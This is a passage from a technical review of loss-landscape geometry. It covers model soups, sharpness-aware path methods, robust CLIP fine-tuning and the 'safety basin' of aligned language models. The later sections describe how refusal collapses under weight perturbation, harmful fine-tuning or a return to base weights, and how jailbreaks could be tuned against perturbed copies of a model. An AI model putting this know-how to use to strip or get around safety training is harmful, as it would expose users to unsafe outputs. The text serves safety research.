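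Soups can also adapt to non-adversarial changes in images. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues combined four vision transformers, including one fine-tuned on unmodified images, and tried 460 mixtures on ImageNet and seven variants of it, such as sketches and corrupted photographs. Choosing the best mixture separately for each dataset gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary training. Using one mixture for all eight datasets gave 59.5%, close to the 60.0% from averaging the four networks' outputs, which takes four times as much computation. About 100 labelled images were enough to choose a good mixture for a new dataset.

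The largest gain was on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The chosen soup reached 67.0%, compared with 59.5% for the adversarially trained network and 30.5% for ordinary training. Its weight on the ordinary network was −0.4, so it moved away from that network's reliance on texture. The 67.0% may be slightly too high, because the same 1,280 images were used to choose the soup and to test it.

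### Flat paths and blurred images

A point on a path can have low loss even if the loss rises steeply on either side. Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, therefore apply SAM to the whole curve. Their method, Sharp Mode Connectivity, uses a cubic Bezier curve with two control points, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and minimises

$$\int_0^1 \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} L_{\text{std}}(\phi(t)+v)\, dt.$$

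At each step, they calculate SAM's gradient at four points on the curve, with $\rho = 0.05$, and use the results to update the control points, keeping the ends fixed. They compared the resulting curve with an ordinary curve between the same two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

The region around the new curve was flatter. At the midpoint, the worst change of length $\rho$ raised the loss by 0.36, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary curve. Calatrava and colleagues also report that the variance of the loss along the curve fell from 0.056 to 0.0021, a factor of about 27, but this variance does not measure how flat the surrounding region is.

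The first variance is also inconsistent with their other figures. On the ordinary curve, the loss averages 0.244 and peaks at 0.285. Since the loss is never negative, its variance can be at most $0.244 \times (0.285 - 0.244)$, or about 0.010, so the new curve reduces the variance by at most a factor of five. A standard deviation of 0.056 would be possible and would give a variance of 0.0031, only 1.5 times that of the new curve.

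On unmodified images, the midpoint of the new curve was only slightly more accurate, at 92.33% compared with 92.07%. The difference was larger on heavily blurred images. The table gives midpoint accuracy at the most severe level of each blur in CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

| Blur | ResNet-18, ordinary curve | ResNet-18, flat curve | VGG16, ordinary curve | VGG16, flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
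| Gaussian | 30.27% | 35.98% | 36.09% | 39.88% |
| Defocus | 46.35% | 52.44% | 45.80% | 49.88% |
| Glass | 40.28% | 41.00% | 44.86% | 46.01% |
| Motion | 55.38% | 58.79% | 54.33% | 57.82% |

The largest gain was 6.09 points, for the ResNet-18 under defocus blur. At the mildest level, the ResNet-18 on the flat curve was slightly worse for three of the four blurs. Calatrava and colleagues used only one pair of end networks for each design, so it is unclear how much the gains would vary between pairs.

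The gains may owe more to SAM than to the path. At the midpoint of a cubic curve, the two control points make up 75% of the mixture, and these were trained with SAM on the flat curve but not on the ordinary one. If SAM makes any network better at recognising blurred images, the midpoint would improve even if the shape of the path made no difference. Calatrava and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an ordinary curve between two networks trained with SAM. A single SAM-trained network would be another useful comparison. The comparisons should also control for computation, since an epoch took 5.6 times as long with their method on a small vision transformer.

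These results concern robustness to corruption, which doesn't establish robustness to an attacker. A blur doesn't depend on which network receives the image, whereas an attacker looks for the change that does the most harm to a particular network. Calatrava and colleagues warn that flatness over the weights doesn't necessarily make a network robust to changed inputs, and they leave tests with FGSM and PGD to future work.

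## Weight geometry in fine-tuned language and vision-language models

Most of the networks in the experiments so far were small image classifiers trained from random weights. Developers pretrain large models at length and then fine-tune them for particular uses. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less than pretraining does. If a useful property holds everywhere near the pretrained weights, fine-tuning that stays nearby should preserve it. If the property depends on only a few weight directions, fine-tuning could preserve it by not moving the weights along those directions.

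### Low-rank updates

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction made of two thin matrices,

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $n_1$ rows and $n_2$ columns, then $B$ is $n_1 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n_2$, where the rank $r$ is small. The correction has $r(n_1+n_2)$ trainable numbers instead of $n_1 n_2$. For a $768 \times 768$ matrix and a rank of 64, that is 98,304 instead of 589,824, or one-sixth as many.

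LoRA learns its directions during fine-tuning, whereas measurements of intrinsic dimension use random directions and Subspace Adversarial Training uses directions from an earlier run. The possible LoRA updates $BA$ don't form a subspace, because the sum of two rank-64 matrices can have rank 128. A low-rank update can also be large, since multiplying $B$ by 1,000 makes the update 1,000 times larger without changing its rank.

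### Making CLIP robust

In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a vision-language model, using low-rank updates. CLIP converts images and captions into lists of features, and classifies an image by finding the class whose caption has the most similar features. It can therefore handle classes that fine-tuning never covered. But it has almost no adversarial robustness, and adversarial fine-tuning has usually made it much less accurate on unmodified images.

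Their method, GRACE, minimises the sum of three losses, with adjustable weights on the last two.

1. The task loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on unmodified images.
2. The sharpness loss is the loss on attacked images when another low-rank matrix $\Delta$ also perturbs the weights in a harmful direction. This is adversarial weight perturbation, except that $\Delta$ has a higher rank (up to 4) in layers where the estimated curvature is higher.
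3. The feature loss compares three feature vectors of length 1 for each image: one for the unmodified image, one for the attacked image and one with perturbed weights. It is the volume of the box that the three vectors span, $\sqrt{|\det G|}$, where $G$ contains their inner products.

A small volume is meant to indicate that the three vectors are close together, but the volume is also zero whenever they lie in one plane, even if they are far apart. For example, if perturbing the weights leaves the features unchanged, the volume is zero however far the attack moves the features.

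Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 CLIP model on ImageNet and attacked it with perturbations of up to 4/255. In the table, "variants" is the average over three altered versions of ImageNet, such as one made of sketches, and "other datasets" is the average over eight datasets not used in fine-tuning. TeCoA and PMG-AFT are earlier methods of adversarial fine-tuning.

| Training | ImageNet | Attacked | Variants | Attacked | Other datasets | Attacked |
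|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 63.35% | 0.00% | 55.58% | 0.00% | 59.31% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86% | 0.00% | 55.98% | 0.00% | 57.21% | 0.00% |
| TeCoA | 52.54% | 24.40% | 37.18% | 17.26% | 38.75% | 20.78% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20% | 26.80% | 41.63% | 18.87% | 45.18% | 22.00% |
| GRACE | 74.21% | 25.44% | 54.41% | 20.55% | 59.61% | 21.10% |

GRACE is about as robust as PMG-AFT and far more accurate on unmodified images. Chopra and colleagues also claim the best adversarial accuracy overall, with an average of 22.44% against 19.57% for PMG-AFT. But one of the four columns in that average measures accuracy on unmodified photographs that classifiers often get wrong, which is why plain CLIP scores 8.82% despite having no robustness. Over the three attacked columns alone, GRACE averages 22.4% and PMG-AFT 22.6%. These columns used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks,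 the version of PGD that maximises the cross-entropy loss, so the full suite might lower the figures.

Flatness is a doubtful explanation for the robustness. The top Hessian eigenvalue was 1.6 for GRACE and 3.5 for ordinary fine-tuning (in the same units), but TeCoA reached 1.8 without any weight perturbation. The measurements also cover only the trainable weights, which for GRACE are the entries of $A$ and $B$. Scaling $A$ up and $B$ down by the same factor changes the measured curvature without changing the model, as with the ReLU layers earlier.

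A low-rank version of TeCoA had an average adversarial score of 22.5%, compared with 22.4% for GRACE, so low-rank training on attacked images can reach this level without perturbing the weights. But it was only 60.0% accurate on unmodified ImageNet images, so something in GRACE preserves ordinary accuracy. The feature loss accounts for only a little of this, because GRACE was still 72.5% accurate without it. Training with the task loss and attacked images, but no weight perturbation, would show whether flatness contributes anything.

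Chopra and colleagues also argue that staying close to the pretrained weights preserves accuracy on other datasets. GRACE moved the weights by 9% of their length, and TeCoA by 47%. But ordinary fine-tuning moved them by 38% and lost only 2 points of accuracy on the other datasets, while PMG-AFT moved them by 13% and lost 14. Reducing the rank of GRACE's updates from 64 to 16 lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74.21% to 72.80%, and accuracy on attacked images from 25.44% to 22.10%.

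### Refusal under random weight changes

In language models, researchers usually most want to preserve the refusal of harmful requests, which developers train into the model during a stage called alignment. A model might keep refusing when someone changes the prompt, adds random numbers to its weights, or trains it further. It can have one of these kinds of robustness without the others.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested random weight changes on four aligned models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They picked a random direction and moved each layer's weights along it by the same fraction $\alpha$ of the length of that layer's weight vector. At each point, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained no standard refusal phrase. Refusal stayed near its original level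 in a region around the aligned weights, which they call the safety basin, and dropped almost in a single step outside it. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA2 than for the 7-billion version.

The distance to the basin's edge depends on the direction. In one example, moving LLaMA2's weights by 25% along a random direction made it comply fluently with a harmful request, but moving them 25% the opposite way did not. Beyond about 40%, the model no longer wrote fluent text, and at 50% its output was gibberish. Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so the score there can't distinguish an unsafe model from a broken one. However, the fluent answer at 25% shows that the model can stop refusing while it still writes fluently. Scoring the outputs with a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text also gave a basin of similar shape.

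Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the test to general knowledge, mathematics and coding. They added independent random noise of the same size $\sigma$ to every weight in every layer, and scored each answer as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe. For Qwen2.5-7B, refusal scores were unchanged up to $\sigma = 0.001$, and mathematics and general knowledge scores up to 0.0015. The coding score fell fairly gradually, from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.54 at 0.0045 and zero at 0.006. Larger Qwen models tolerated more noise, and the smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin.

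Peng and colleagues had found that LLaMA2's scores on three knowledge tests declined gradually, and concluded that the basin was specific to safety. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. If noise steadily lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 10%, a score based on that probability falls from the start. If there is only one wrong answer and the model always gives its most probable answer, a right-or-wrong score stays at 1 until the probability falls below 50%, then drops to 0. Chen and colleagues' own landscape was smooth when they used probabilities.

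They argue that the basin is more than a threshold effect, because the model's wording often changes inside it while the final answer stays correct. But marking an answer right or wrong is itself a threshold that ignores the wording, so a flat basin in these scores doesn't mean that the underlying loss is flat.

The loss landscape around the weights seems to change during pretraining. In a small GPT-2 model, Chen and colleagues saw the basin widen as pretraining went on. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) also reports that models move from sharper to flatter regions early in pretraining. By contrast, *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2023) found that the loss varied more sharply around pretrained weights than around random initial ones. The starting points explain much of the difference, because an untrained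 model's predictions are little better than chance and changing its weights can't make them much worse.

### Further training

A model's tolerance of random noise in its weights is weak evidence that it will withstand further training. Qwen2.5-7B kept a refusal score of at least 0.9 under noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.003$. (Chen and colleagues give values of up to 0.03 elsewhere, which are hard to reconcile with their finding that coding fails completely at 0.006.) In a model with 7 billion weights, noise at $\sigma = 0.003$ has a length of about $0.003 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 251$, while the aligned model is only 26 away from its base model. Moving the weights back to the base model, about a tenth of the length of the noise, would therefore undo the alignment completely.

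Random weight changes mostly miss the harmful directions, as in Stutz and colleagues' image classifiers. Noise of length 251 typically moves the weights only 0.003 along the line to the base model, about one nine-thousandth of the distance. When Chen and colleagues instead searched for the worst direction, the smallest step they tried destroyed every ability they measured.

Fine-tuning directions lie between these extremes. Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights along three of them, by the same distances as for the noise.

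- Toward the developer's own long-context version, refusal held up about as well as it did under random noise.
- Toward a version fine-tuned on general instructions, performance fell sooner.
- Toward a version fine-tuned on harmful examples, refusal collapsed quickly, but the scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed intact.

They nevertheless propose that well-meant fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise, since it is intended to improve the model. The second direction shows that fine-tuning can do more damage than noise, at least when the new data differ from the original training data.

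Their formal guarantee covers every direction, but only for a model whose weights receive fresh random noise before use. Let $p$ be the average score of such noisy models before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance $D$, the average score afterwards is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The bound holds because the clouds of noisy models before and after the move largely overlap when $D$ is much smaller than $\sigma$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$, the guaranteed score is 0.5 at a distance of 0.0038 and 0.02 at a distance of 0.01. Even the shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues list moved the weights by 0.071, so the guarantee says nothing useful about it.

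Peng and colleagues examined the path of harmful fine-tuning. LLaMA2 complied with 0.2% of 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning and with over 85% after training on a small set of harmful examples. Adding safe examples to the same kind of training kept the rate at 0.2%. In their plots, the run without safe examples leaves the safety basin, while the run with them stays inside. The plots describe the outcome more than they explain it, since any path from a model that refuses to one that complies has to cross the edge of the basin somewhere.

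The VISAGE score is meant to predict how well a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning. It is the average share of requests that the model refuses when its weights are randomly changed by up to 50%, leaving out points where it refuses none. A model that refuses everything up to a change of 5% and nothing beyond would therefore score the same as one that refuses everything up to 40% and nothing beyond. LLaMA2 scored higher than Vicuna (85 against 73) and complied slightly less often after harmful fine-tuning (85.2% against 89.2% with the smallest set of examples), but two models are too few to establish a trend.

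Chen and colleagues have better evidence that widening the basin helps. They pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights while adding noise to the weights, then fine-tuned it on instructions. Fine-tuning raised its loss on text like the pretraining data from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with a rise from 2.94 to 3.49 for a model pretrained without noise. The noise therefore reduced forgetting, and it raised the loss before fine-tuning by only 0.03. The experiment did not test refusal or deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

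### Changed prompts

An aligned model can be well inside its safety basin and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. Peng and colleagues tried six published jailbreaks against LLaMA2, and four worked. Small random changes to the weights made these four much less effective, presumably because they had been tuned to the original weights. Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker could instead tune prompts against many perturbed copies of the model at once.

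The basin in which a model refuses also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Removing the prompt from one version of Mistral lowered its VISAGE score from 74 to 21, although the weights stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues try to derive robustness to changed prompts from robustness to weight changes. A language model's first layer looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token (a word or part of a word). Replacing a token has the same effect on this layer as changing the stored embedding, so the guarantee above applies with $D$ as the distance between the two embeddings. The guarantee is useful only when this distance is tiny, and they say that only a small fraction of token replacements, such as adding a space before a word, change the model's input so little. They describe the argument as heuristic and exclude attacks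 that substantially change how the text divides into tokens.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

Several proposed defences assume that refusal depends on its own small set of weight directions, so developers can remove those directions from any fine-tuning update and keep the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

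They subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and found the directions that account for most of the change in each weight matrix. With the first $k$ directions as the columns of $U_k$, a later fine-tuning update $\Delta$ splits into two parts,

$$\Delta = U_k U_k^\top \Delta + (I - U_k U_k^\top)\Delta,$$

the part inside the candidate safety subspace and the part outside. They repeated the tests with models trained only to give safe answers, in case ordinary alignment mixes safety with other skills.

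Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers. Both updates had about the same share of their squared length inside the subspace, no more than in a random one, whereas a subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful update. Keeping only the part of an update inside the subspace tended to make both the useful and the harmful effects stronger than keeping a random part did, though the differences were sometimes small. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, keeping 75% of the directions gave a harmfulness of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.56 for random directions.

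Next, they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and tried to filter the harm out of the resulting update. For Qwen2.5-7B, the full update raised accuracy from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96. Keeping half of the directions lowered harmfulness to between 1.46 and 1.60, depending on which ones they kept, but accuracy fell to 75 or 76%. The filter therefore removed most of the accuracy gain along with half to three quarters of the added harm.

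Because the candidate directions might be the wrong ones, Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change refusal in opposite ways, so if they shared a safety subspace, their main directions should overlap strongly. Instead, the strongest overlap was between useful and harmful fine-tuning. These two updates started from the same aligned model, which could explain some of the overlap. But for the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one, even though the safety and harmful data came from the same collection.

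These tests rule out the most obvious candidates, but a safety subspace could still exist among directions in which the weights move very little. In Song and colleagues' valley, the network did not learn along the directions with the largest gradients, so the size of a change along a direction is a poor guide to its importance.

Chen and colleagues found a harmful direction that destroyed refusal but left other abilities intact. This can be consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' results, although the two may seem to conflict. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and refusal increases with $w_1 - w_2$ and mathematical ability with $w_2$. Harmful training that changes the weights by $(-1, 0)$ weakens refusal without affecting mathematics. Mathematics training that changes them by $(0, 1)$ also weakens refusal. Removing the part of this update that affects refusal leaves $(0.5, 0.5)$,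 which preserves refusal but loses half the gain in mathematics.

In this example, the loss comes from filtering a finished update. If the developer filtered every training step, as Subspace Adversarial Training does, the weights could continue to $(1, 1)$, which gives the full gain in mathematics and leaves refusal intact. Ponkshe and colleagues' main tests filter finished updates, so fine-tuning cannot compensate for the filter. Repeating them with a filter at every step would show whether the trade-off they found is unavoidable or partly due to when the filtering happens.
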